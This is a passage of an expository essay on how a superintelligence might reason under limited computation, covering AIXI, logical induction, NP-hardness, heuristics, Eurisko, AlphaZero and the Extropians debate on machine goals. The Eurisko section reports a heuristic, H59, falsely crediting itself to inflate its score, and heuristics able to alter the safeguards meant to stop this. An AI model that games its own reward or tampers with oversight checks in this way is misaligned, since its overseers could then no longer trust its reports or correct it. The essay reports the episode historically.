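No computer, however fast, can carry out the method. At step 3, some programs will have printed the right bits so far and still be running without printing any more. They may print another bit later, or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. A computer can run more programs for longer, and its estimate of the total weight will rise towards the true value, but it can never work out how far below that value the estimate still is.

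AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds actions. At each step the machine acts, and its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The hypotheses are now programs that take in the machine's actions and print observations and rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that reproduce its whole history, weights them by length as before, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

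For example, suppose that only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI has one action remaining and can press a left or a right button. The left button earns 5 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 5 = 4. The right button earns 2 if the shorter program is correct and 20 if the longer one is, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6. AIXI therefore presses the right button, even though the left would earn more under the shorter program, which is the simplest explanation of its history. When more steps remain, AIXI looks ahead through every possible continuation, taking the best action at each of its own turns and the weighted average of the possible outcomes at each of the environment's turns.

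AIXI cannot be computed either, because it relies on the same weights. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs time of the order of *t* × 2ˡ for every action, and 2ˡ is already about 10³⁰ when *l* is 100. This version uses a program's estimate of its own future reward only after finding a proof that the program never overestimates, so it uses deduction to check finished programs.

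Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of programming language. Changing the language alters the length of every program by at most a constant, but the constant can be large. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter built languages in which the shortest programs describe a world where departing from a fixed routine ends all reward permanently. AIXI follows the routine as long as it earns a reasonable reward, so it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards.

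### A law of thought or a design for a mind

I. J. Good was a leading Bayesian statistician, but he did not expect a superintelligence to work by applying Bayes' rule at every step. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. These include designing machines, so it could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought the first such machine would probably contain an enormous artificial neural network, which its builders would partly organise in advance and partly train by reinforcement. He suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with closer tuning between two neurons making a stronger connection. The network is the mechanism in his account, and probability is a way to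 measure how strongly one thing suggests another.

Yudkowsky holds a similar view but puts it more strongly. In his post *Searching for Bayes-Structure* (2008), he argued that a mind that arrives at true beliefs must contain some roughly Bayesian process, and works only to the extent that it does. He explained the idea to the science journalist John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by comparing Bayes' theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Every car engine obeys that law, but a Honda does not contain the idealised heat engine of a physics textbook. When Horgan asked about the theory that the brain is Bayesian, Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is not literally a Bayesian engine and that much of it would look ad hoc.

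This claim limits what a superintelligence could achieve by any method of reasoning. It doesn't predict whether the system would calculate probabilities, follow learned habits or do something else, and Yudkowsky explicitly allows for an accurate mind that never represents a probability. To see the limit, suppose that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a machine reports with well-founded 99% confidence that a particular patient has it. The odds have moved from 1:999 to 99:1, so the machine's evidence must have been about 99,000 times more likely if the patient has the disease than if not. A neural network needs evidence that strong just as a statistician does, and 99% confidence based on much weaker evidence, such as a blurry photograph, would be unjustified.

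The claim is less useful for explaining a particular mind after the fact, because an observer who can choose any prior can describe a very wide range of behaviour as Bayesian, including behaviour that works badly. The phrase "to the extent that it approximates" also requires a measure of how close an approximation is, and neither the post nor the interview provides one. Without that measure, we can't rank two designs by how Bayesian they are and predict that the higher-ranked one will perform better.

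### Goertzel and Wang on limited minds

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised this problem with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser, 2012). Goertzel disputed the premises of Cox's and de Finetti's arguments. Cox requires every route to a conclusion to yield the same estimate, and Goertzel thought that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could manage this. He concluded that the theorems do not apply to any real intelligence. He still used probability in his own design, OpenCog, which combined a probabilistic reasoning engine and a preference for short programs, taken from Solomonoff, with other methods.

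Muehlhauser replied that probability theory is an ideal that finite minds can approximate, and that science succeeds better than faith because it approximates the ideal better. He said that if he wanted a machine with the most accurate possible model of reality, he would build it from computable approximations to Solomonoff induction and Bayesian decision theory. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing resources are extremely restricted. He called it an act of faith to assume that this must approximate the best way to reason with unlimited resources. Muehlhauser agreed that no machine would use the uncomputable methods in practice, and said he had meant that they are optimal given infinite computation.

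Goertzel's argument is the stronger one. The best method for a reasoner without limits may be a poor guide for one with limits, and moving only partway towards the ideal can make results worse. Suppose a driver overestimates both the distance to the airport and her average speed by 20%. Her estimate of the journey time is exactly right. If she corrects only the speed, she will expect the drive to take 20% longer than it does. Yudkowsky described this effect to Horgan as a "Valley of Bad Rationality", in which someone whose errors had cancelled out becomes half-rational and does worse, though he thought people should not worry about it much. Approximating probability may still be a good strategy, and Goertzel's own use of it suggests that it often helps. But the theorems of Cox and de Finetti do not guarantee that it will, so its success has to be tested by experiment.

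In Muehlhauser (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, went further by defining intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. On his view, a mind always has too little time and information, and it faces questions it did not foresee. AIXI is not intelligent by this definition because it has unlimited computing power. Wang thought conclusions about AIXI had hardly any bearing on his own system, NARS, because NARS was not an approximation of AIXI. Muehlhauser answered that his own definition of intelligence, using resources efficiently to achieve goals, covers both kinds of system. Wang objected that such a broad definition may not support any interesting conclusions about either.

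NARS uses a logic that Wang designed for these conditions. Each statement has a frequency, which is the proportion of the evidence that supports it, and a confidence, which grows with the amount of evidence. With Wang's usual setting, the confidence after w observations is w/(w + 1). If 9 ravens out of 10 are black, "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.91. If 900 out of 1,000 are black, the frequency is the same but the confidence is about 0.999. Another observation can always change both numbers, so no statement about experience becomes an axiom.

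A Bayesian can draw the same distinction without a new logic. She spreads her belief over all the possible proportions of black ravens, and the spread is wide after 10 birds and narrow after 1,000. Cheeseman made a similar reply in 1985, when he blamed some objections to probability on confusion between a probability and the uncertainty about it. But this method requires a list of possibilities and a prior over them, and if the true answer is missing from the list, she can't add it by applying Bayes' rule. Wang is right that a limited mind will often be in that position. That doesn't show that his logic is the best solution, since he has no optimality theorem for bounded reasoners either.

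### The uncomputed digit of pi

Even a reasoner with a perfect list of possibilities needs something that no real mind has. Logical omniscience is the idealised assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who has not computed that digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 0.1. The rules of probability forbid this:

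1. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A.
2. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then the claim follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so, given those axioms, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it.
3. The claim must therefore be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has a probability of 1.

If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim a probability of 0. Either way, a perfect Bayesian is certain of the answer without calculating it.

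The person's uncertainty about the digit differs from her uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight, because she can work out the digit by thinking, without new evidence from the world. Her computer could calculate this digit in moments. A superintelligence could calculate vastly more digits, but there would still be some it had not computed, as well as conjectures it had not proved and programs too slow for it to run. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and later writers proposed relaxing the first rule until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what she should believe before she has a proof. In 2013, for instance, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Mathematicians took this as encouraging for the twin prime conjecture, which puts the distance at 2, but standard probability theory gave them no way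 to work out how much more confident to be.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), proposed a partial solution. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 0.1. Prices change daily. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner tries to price sentences correctly before their proofs arrive.

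The traders in this market are computer programs. Each day a trader sees the prices so far and places orders. It must compute its strategy efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some power of the number of days. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the prover proves it on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day has risked $50 by then. From that day on it pays 50 cents for something worth a dollar, and its profits grow without limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

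This weakens de Finetti's condition where it was too strict. The bookmaker who knows the factors of 391 can still win 60p, but no efficient bookmaker can go on winning forever at limited risk. Traders can also be useful with very little knowledge. If a sentence and its negation together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and profit without knowing what the sentence means. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, explains the general idea that if prices fail to reflect a pattern an efficient method can find, a trader that knows the pattern can profit. Prices that no trader can exploit must therefore reflect the pattern.

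The algorithm that meets the criterion sets the prices for day n like this:

1. It works through a list that contains every efficient trader, and considers the first n of them.
2. It scales down each trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than a fixed budget. It does this for budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on.
3. It merges all these into a single large trader, with less weight on traders further down the list and on larger budgets. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
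4. It searches for prices at which the large trader's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The large trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, which never adds up to more than $1. It cannot exploit the market, so no efficient trader can.

In step 4, the orders depend on the prices and the prices on the orders, so suitable prices may not exist. One difficult case is the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". At 40 cents it is true, so a trader should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so a trader should sell. If the trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there is no price at which it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, then guarantees that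 suitable prices exist, and the algorithm finds close enough ones by trying one set after another.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that versions of ten others follow. The price of every sentence settles in the long run, and the final prices obey the rules of probability. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. A sentence that the axioms leave undecided keeps a price strictly between $0 and $1. If a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, the market learns to price the nth theorem close to $1 by day n, even when its proof would take far longer to find. The market also learns to trust its own future prices in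 most cases, which Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner that relies on proof alone. In the limit, its predictions do at least as well as Solomonoff's, again up to a constant.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". Its brute-force search makes it too slow to use, and we can't in general compute when its prices will become reliable. If we could, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking the price after that date. A price too low for a theorem would show that no proof exists. But no procedure can decide this for every sentence. The algorithm also can't focus on a chosen question, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it prices everything else.

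Because of these limits, logical induction addresses only part of Goertzel's complaint. It gives a computable standard for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient, which Cox and de Finetti did not. But its guarantees concern the long run, and a market still meets the criterion if someone replaces its prices for the first million days with nonsense. A machine that has to answer by a deadline needs guarantees about how well it will reason by then.

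Later researchers have worked on some of the gaps. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) deals with sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute, on which a simple market in proofs would never pay out. Logical induction handles these by valuing shares across all the truth assignments not yet ruled out. The paper instead proposes a market where people trade options on such sentences. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer addressed decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent considers efficient programs that each recommend an action and promise a reward for it, keeps testing them, and follows those that deliver the rewards they promise. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run.

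Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm, which uses simulated traders, as a practical design for a mind. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, which is useless as a program but has influenced practical methods for combining the predictions of many experts. They expect practical systems that reason about programs, or about themselves, will certainly use heuristics and approximations, and they hope designers can judge these against a theory of what good reasoning would achieve.

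## Heuristics: why limited computation favours them

A computer could run the logical induction algorithm, but far too slowly for anyone to use it. Exact methods for much humbler problems often have the same defect, and this gives the main argument that a superintelligence would rely on heuristics:

1. For many important problems, nobody knows an exact method that is efficient in every case.
2. A superintelligence would have finite time, memory and energy.
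3. It would therefore often have to settle for methods that do not guarantee the best answer, or do not guarantee any answer by the time it needs one.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The first describes only what people know today, and a superintelligence might discover better algorithms. But computer scientists have reasons to think that no efficient exact methods exist for a large class of problems.

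### The shortest route through 20 cities

A salesman has to visit 20 cities, including his home city, and return home by the shortest route. He can visit the other 19 in 19 × 18 × 17 × … × 1 different orders. Each tour has the same length in both directions, so half of these are duplicates, which leaves about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years to check them all, or 38 years if there were one more city.

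Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster exact method in 1962. Suppose the salesman started in London, has visited Leeds, York and Derby in some order, and is now in Hull. That order does not affect the best way to finish the tour, because the remaining cities are the same. The method therefore keeps only the shortest route from London to Hull through those three cities and discards the other five. It does this for every set of cities and every possible last stop, starting with small sets and building up to the whole tour. For n cities this takes roughly n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which would take the same computer less than half a second.

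But each extra city slightly more than doubles the work. Sixty cities would take the computer about 130,000 years. A computer a million times faster could handle fewer than 20 extra cities in the same time, so a superintelligence could not overcome this kind of growth by speed alone.

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving every case of it would also give efficient methods for thousands of other problems, in areas such as scheduling and circuit design. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Nobody has found an efficient method for any of these problems in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either.

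Even so, people sometimes solve very large cases exactly. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes a tour that would take 178 days to walk and a proof that no other order is shorter by the walking times used. The tour was first found by a heuristic program called LKH, which starts with any tour and keeps replacing a few of its links with shorter ones. Three separate runs had arrived at the same length by mid-December, but the team needed another two months to prove that this was the minimum. The proof relied on the heuristic's result, which let the exact program discard any group of tours that was bound to be longer.

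The computing time needed for an exact answer also varies enormously from case to case. In the University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea*, a desktop computer found the shortest tour of 383 mountains in 0.88 seconds. Finding the shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs took University of Waterloo researchers 250 years of computer time, spread over many machines. So particular cases of a hard problem, even big ones, can sometimes be solved exactly, but nobody can count on it.

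### Bayesian inference and the worst case

Reasoning with probabilities has the same difficulty. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as "flat battery", "click" and "headlights work", with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. The tables may be small, but 100 yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values. Calculating the probability of one variable given some evidence can require adding up the probabilities of a vast number of these combinations.

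In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that this is because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the letters of a logical formula makes the formula true. The network represents each letter by a fair coin toss and has another variable that is true exactly when the formula is. If a three-letter formula is true under only one of the eight assignments, that variable has a 1/8 probability of being true. If no assignment works, the probability is 0. A quick way to calculate this probability would therefore be a quick way to decide whether any given formula can be true.

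An approximate answer might seem good enough, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is NP-hard too. Suppose that a program can estimate any probability in such a network with an error below 0.5, which is a very loose requirement. Someone could use it to solve a formula like this:

- Take it as evidence that the formula is true, and ask for the probability that the letter A is true.
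- If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above 0, so some solution has A true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability is below 1, so some solution has A false.
- Fix A accordingly, then do the same for B, and so on.
- Check whether the finished assignment makes the formula true. If it does not, the formula has no solution.

This is a problem for Muehlhauser's plan to build a machine from computable approximations to Bayesian reasoning, since no general method is likely to approximate quickly and reliably in every network. But Huggins also describes a later random-sampling algorithm by Dagum and Luby that is efficient if changing a variable's causes never changes its probabilities by too large a factor. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6, for example, is small enough. The hard networks are those with variables that are impossible given one cause and certain given another, or nearly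 so, because such variables let the network encode a logical formula or something close to one.

A broader objection to all these results is that a proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns the worst cases, and is little evidence of how hard the cases that people or superintelligences usually meet are. Satisfiability, the standard example, was the first problem to be recognised as hard in this sense, yet engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs, with formulas that contain hundreds of thousands of letters and sometimes millions. A modern solver guesses the value of one letter, works out which other values must follow, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it deduces which combination of guesses caused it and records a new rule that forbids that combination. The solver chooses which letter to guess next by a heuristic,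 often favouring letters that appeared in recent contradictions. Every rule it records is a valid deduction, so the solver is correct whenever it concludes that a formula has no solution.

This success weakens the argument considerably. Formulas that come from circuits have a structure that solvers can exploit, and many of a superintelligence's problems might too. But solvers do not guarantee an answer in any reasonable time. A child can see that 50 pigeons can't fit into 49 holes without sharing, but the standard solvers can't settle the question in a reasonable time when it is written as a formula in the usual way. Some problems are also hard by design. People who devise ciphers look for problems with no shortcuts, and a superintelligence trying to read someone else's messages would face the ones they chose. Only the second half of the conclusion still holds: the machine will often have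 to use a method that usually finishes in time, without knowing that it will finish this time.

### When to stop thinking

Herbert Simon, one of the designers of Logic Theorist, argued in the 1950s that economists credited people with far more knowledge and computing power than they have. His alternative, bounded rationality, means choosing well given limited time, memory and information. Someone selling a house can't compare every offer she might receive. Simon suggested that she sets a level that would satisfy her and takes the first offer that reaches it, lowering the level if no such offer comes. He called this "satisficing".

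Simon's account doesn't specify how high the level should be. I. J. Good's answer was to treat thinking as an action that takes effort. Under ordinary or "type I" rationality, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, ignoring the effort of working out which action that is. Under Good's "type II rationality", the agent includes that effort in the calculation.

For example, suppose a traveller can buy a train ticket now or spend another ten minutes looking for a cheaper one. Looking would cost her £1 worth of time, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that she would find a ticket £4 cheaper. If she finds nothing, she can still buy the first one. The expected gain from looking is 0.2 × £4 = £0.80, which is less than the £1 cost, so she should stop. She should continue only if the chance is above 25%, where the expected gain exceeds £1.

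A superintelligence would do the same calculation with different numbers. If the equivalent of ten minutes of her searching cost it only a penny, it should continue until the chance of saving £4 fell to 0.25%, so it would search much longer than she does. It would have less reason to search that long if thinking delayed something urgent, such as an answer to a competitor that thinks equally fast.

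The 20% is itself an estimate, and the traveller could spend time improving it. But she should first ask whether a better estimate is worth the time, and answering that takes time as well. At some point she has to stop calculating and use a guess or a habit.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. They define V(p, M, E) as the expected utility of running program p on machine M in environment E. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V. Because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, V already accounts for any utility lost to slow thinking. A program can therefore be bounded optimal without ever calculating the value of further thought, provided that it tends to stop thinking at good times.

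Russell and Subramanian's main example was a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter passes its camera every 50 milliseconds. One program reads an address in 40 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time. Another is right 99% of the time but takes 80 milliseconds, so it misses every second letter. Out of 100 letters, the faster program sorts 90 correctly and the more accurate one about 50. On a machine twice as fast, the more accurate program takes 40 milliseconds and sorts 99 correctly. The best program therefore depends on the machine as well as the task, and a heuristic that works best on a slow machine may be the wrong choice once more computation is available.

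Goertzel's dispute with Muehlhauser over limited minds lacked this definition, which specifies what "the best way to reason" means for a machine with particular limits. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so a best one exists, but the definition rarely identifies it, and finding it may be harder than any task the program has to do. Russell and Subramanian therefore also defined a weaker standard, under which a program need only match the best one when given a machine faster by some constant factor, and only on sufficiently complex problems. Neither standard favours heuristics by definition. For the easy theorems of *Principia*, a bounded-optimal program might well use Hao Wang's exact procedure.

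### Eurisko

If a superintelligence needs heuristics, people could write them or it could find them itself. People wrote the heuristics in Logic Theorist, while Douglas Lenat, before he began Cyc, tried to make a program that would find its own.

Lenat's earlier program, AM (the Automated Mathematician), looked for new mathematical concepts but not for new heuristics. He started it with 115 concepts from set theory and about 240 heuristics for modifying and combining them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM's results got worse after about 200 discoveries. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, and the share of its new concepts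 that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets worked poorly in number theory, and that the program needed new ones for each new field.

In Eurisko, the successor to AM, heuristics were concepts like any other, so the program could apply one heuristic to another. Lenat's *EURISKO* describes an example involving a heuristic called H12. H12 had worked many times, and another heuristic was to generalise anything that often worked, so Eurisko replaced an "and" with an "or" in the test for when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that test much more often but was useful no more often than the original, so Eurisko deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake and recorded how each performed. One of the surviving rules was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

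Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, each with about 50 features to choose, so there were too many designs to test one by one. Most players in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start from and left it running at night, for a total of about 1,300 hours of computing. Eurisko altered the design, simulated battles between the old version and the new, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. One of these rules was to choose values close to the extreme, but not the most extreme.

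The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships and destroyed 5. That left the opponent with 15 ships against Eurisko's 81, and after five exchanges the opponent had none. Eurisko won the tournament, and won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he did not enter.

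Lenat credited himself with 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%, since he went through the results each morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He also admitted that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. Under the rules, for instance, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This helped win the game but had little application to real navies.

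Another loophole was in Eurisko itself. Each heuristic had a score for its worth, which rose when it contributed to valuable discoveries. A new heuristic called H59 quickly reached almost the maximum score of 999. Lenat then discovered that whenever a valuable conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found this kind of false credit hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he put in the program, so he eventually moved a small part of the code out of their reach. On another occasion, a new heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic the program had written, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

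Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, acknowledged that learning new heuristics was much harder than expected. AM stored each mathematical concept as a few lines of LISP code. LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code often produced another meaningful concept. A heuristic took far more code, and a similar change nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat therefore broke each heuristic into many small parts with standard purposes. As the average part shrank from 60 lines to 3, more of the changes produced something useful.

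This helped, but Eurisko's rules for finding new rules eventually ran out of useful suggestions, as AM's rules for finding concepts had done. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting. Only 11 of these were valuable heuristics, and none was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Lenat came to believe that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common sense, which Eurisko lacked. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 because they saw no alternative, though they thought it unlikely to succeed.

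It is hard to know how far to trust this diagnosis. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and failed. Eurisko has the same problem. Lenat did not release its code, and *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, complained that nobody seemed to have confirmed the results. *Found*, a thread on a retrocomputing forum, has since announced that AM's code, and perhaps Eurisko's, has turned up in public archives. The tournament wins are real, but we can't tell from them which heuristics mattered or how much Lenat's morning corrections contributed.

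### AlphaZero and Stockfish

In 2017, AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, acquired much better heuristics for chess without anyone writing them. Its programmers gave it the rules of the game and a neural network. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability, which suggests where to look, and estimates who will win. AlphaZero uses both to search ahead. After each game against itself, a training procedure adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest. The search therefore improves the heuristics, which in turn improve later searches. In the version that DeepMind published in 2018, thousands of specialised chips played about 44 million training games of chess in nine hours.

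AlphaZero's main opponent was Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, which scored positions with a formula that people had written and tuned. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero's network did far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish did, on chips built for that purpose, so AlphaZero used more than a thousandth of Stockfish's computing power. Nobody has found a fully fair way to compare the two kinds of hardware. Still, the match showed that judging fewer positions well could beat judging many more crudely. Searching many positions remained useful, though. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that was quick enough to use with its fast search, and the program became much stronger.

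AlphaZero also avoided two of Eurisko's difficulties. A small change to one of a network's weights usually changes its play only slightly, whereas a small change to a symbolic rule could turn it into nonsense. AlphaZero's network also had no way to alter the recorded result of a game, so it could not raise its own score as H59 did. But chess was an unusually favourable subject because its rules are exact, a game takes very little computation to simulate, and everyone agrees who won. Lenat had listed a way to simulate or carry out experiments among the requirements for automated discovery. A program cannot play out 44 million cases to learn how a new law will affect wages.

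### When a simple rule predicts better

The case for heuristics so far has been that exact methods, though better, need too much computation. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that when data are scarce, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than a method that weighs all of it, even if computation is unlimited.

One of his examples is a rule called "take the best". Someone using it to judge which of two German cities is larger checks clues in order of how reliable they have been, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a team in the top football league. She decides by the first clue on which the cities differ and ignores the rest. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every clue a weight, on 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices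 and school dropout rates. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take the best to 71%, although take the best used only about a third as many clues.

The explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the error a method makes on average, however often someone repeats the exercise with fresh data. Variance measures how much its answers jump about from one sample to the next. Leaving aside unpredictable noise, they combine as follows:

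expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose that a café owner opens a second branch and wants to estimate how many bowls of soup it will sell on an average day. Her rule of thumb is to assume the same number as at the first branch, which happens to be 2 too low. The rule ignores the new branch's sales, so its variance is 0 and its squared error is always 2² = 4. Alternatively, she can average the new branch's sales so far. This has no bias, but if daily sales have a standard deviation of 6 bowls, the average over n days has a variance of 36/n:

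| Days of sales | Error of the rule of thumb | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 |

The rule of thumb is better in the first week and worse after the ninth day. Regression similarly did worse than the take-the-best heuristic because, with few examples, it fitted its weights to chance patterns in the data.

Gigerenzer's evidence is good, but his simple rules beat ordinary regression, which is not the best method a superintelligence could use. Ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit past data, and these may not give the best predictions. On the ninth day, the café owner could take the midpoint between her rule and the average. This halves the bias to 1, which is still 1 when squared, and cuts the variance to a quarter, which is also 1. Her expected squared error is therefore 2, half that of either method alone. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt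 Jones and Bradley Love showed that simple rules of Gigerenzer's kind can be extreme cases of Bayesian regression, with a prior so strong that it overrides much of the data. Priors of medium strength usually predicted best. A reasoner with a suitable prior and enough computing power therefore wouldn't need the simple rule, though it may not know enough to choose such a prior.

More data would also remove much of the rule's advantage, but the amount needed is sometimes enormous. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 methods for calculating the best way to divide money among investments, and found that none was consistently better than dividing it equally. They estimated that the standard method would need about 250 years of monthly data to beat equal division with 25 investments, and about 500 years with 50. A superintelligence could process 500 years of prices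 in moments, but most companies have no price records going back that far, and a market is unlikely to behave the same way for that long.

Whether simple rules would still be useful to a mind with far more data therefore depends on the subject. In chess it can generate as many games as it likes, and a complicated learned evaluation beats a simple formula. In medicine it could learn from millions of patients, while a doctor learns from thousands, so many of the doctor's rules of thumb would stop being useful to it. It would still have few examples of rare events and none of unprecedented ones, such as a negotiation between two superintelligences.

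## Whether an intelligent machine needs goals: the Extropians debate of 1998 and 1999

A heuristic can help a machine reach a goal, but the goal has to come from something else. Lenat decided which discoveries counted as valuable for Eurisko, and AlphaZero's programmers set up its training so that it learned to win. In 1998 and 1999, members of the Extropians mailing list argued about whether a superintelligence would need anyone to give it a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that it could start with no goal and derive one by logic. A day after he posted the most formal version of this argument, he decided that a superintelligence would probably have no goal system at all. Nick Bostrom replied that goals are part of what intelligent behaviour means.

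The Extropians list attracted people who hoped to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind through technology. Bostrom, who posted to it as a student in London, recalls in *Apology for an Old Email* that it was unmoderated and very noisy, with occasional interesting ideas. Yudkowsky was 19 and self-taught. Other members who wrote about machine minds included the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, and Billy Brown, Dan Fabulich and Eugene Leitl, though nobody on the list had a machine on which to test their ideas. Members used "Singularity" for the upheaval that the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to cause.

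### A goal from a blank slate

In September 1998 Yudkowsky announced *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a half-finished design for a machine that would improve itself. One section described "interim goal systems", his name for a way such a machine could start with no goals and still find something to do. He applied the same reasoning to himself. In December he told the list that his wish to bring about the Singularity followed from a short chain of logic. On 12 January 1999 he wrote that he wanted a chain that started from a blank slate, and that he now had such a chain.

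The version that Yudkowsky posted on 24 February 1999, in a thread about "posthuman mind control", goes roughly like this:

1. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. The machine doesn't know how probable each case is.
2. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices are equally good, so this case cannot affect which choice is best.
3. The machine can therefore act as if some goal has value, without believing that one does.
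4. Call that unknown goal G. Whatever the machine knows that bears on G gives it a reason to prefer some actions to others.

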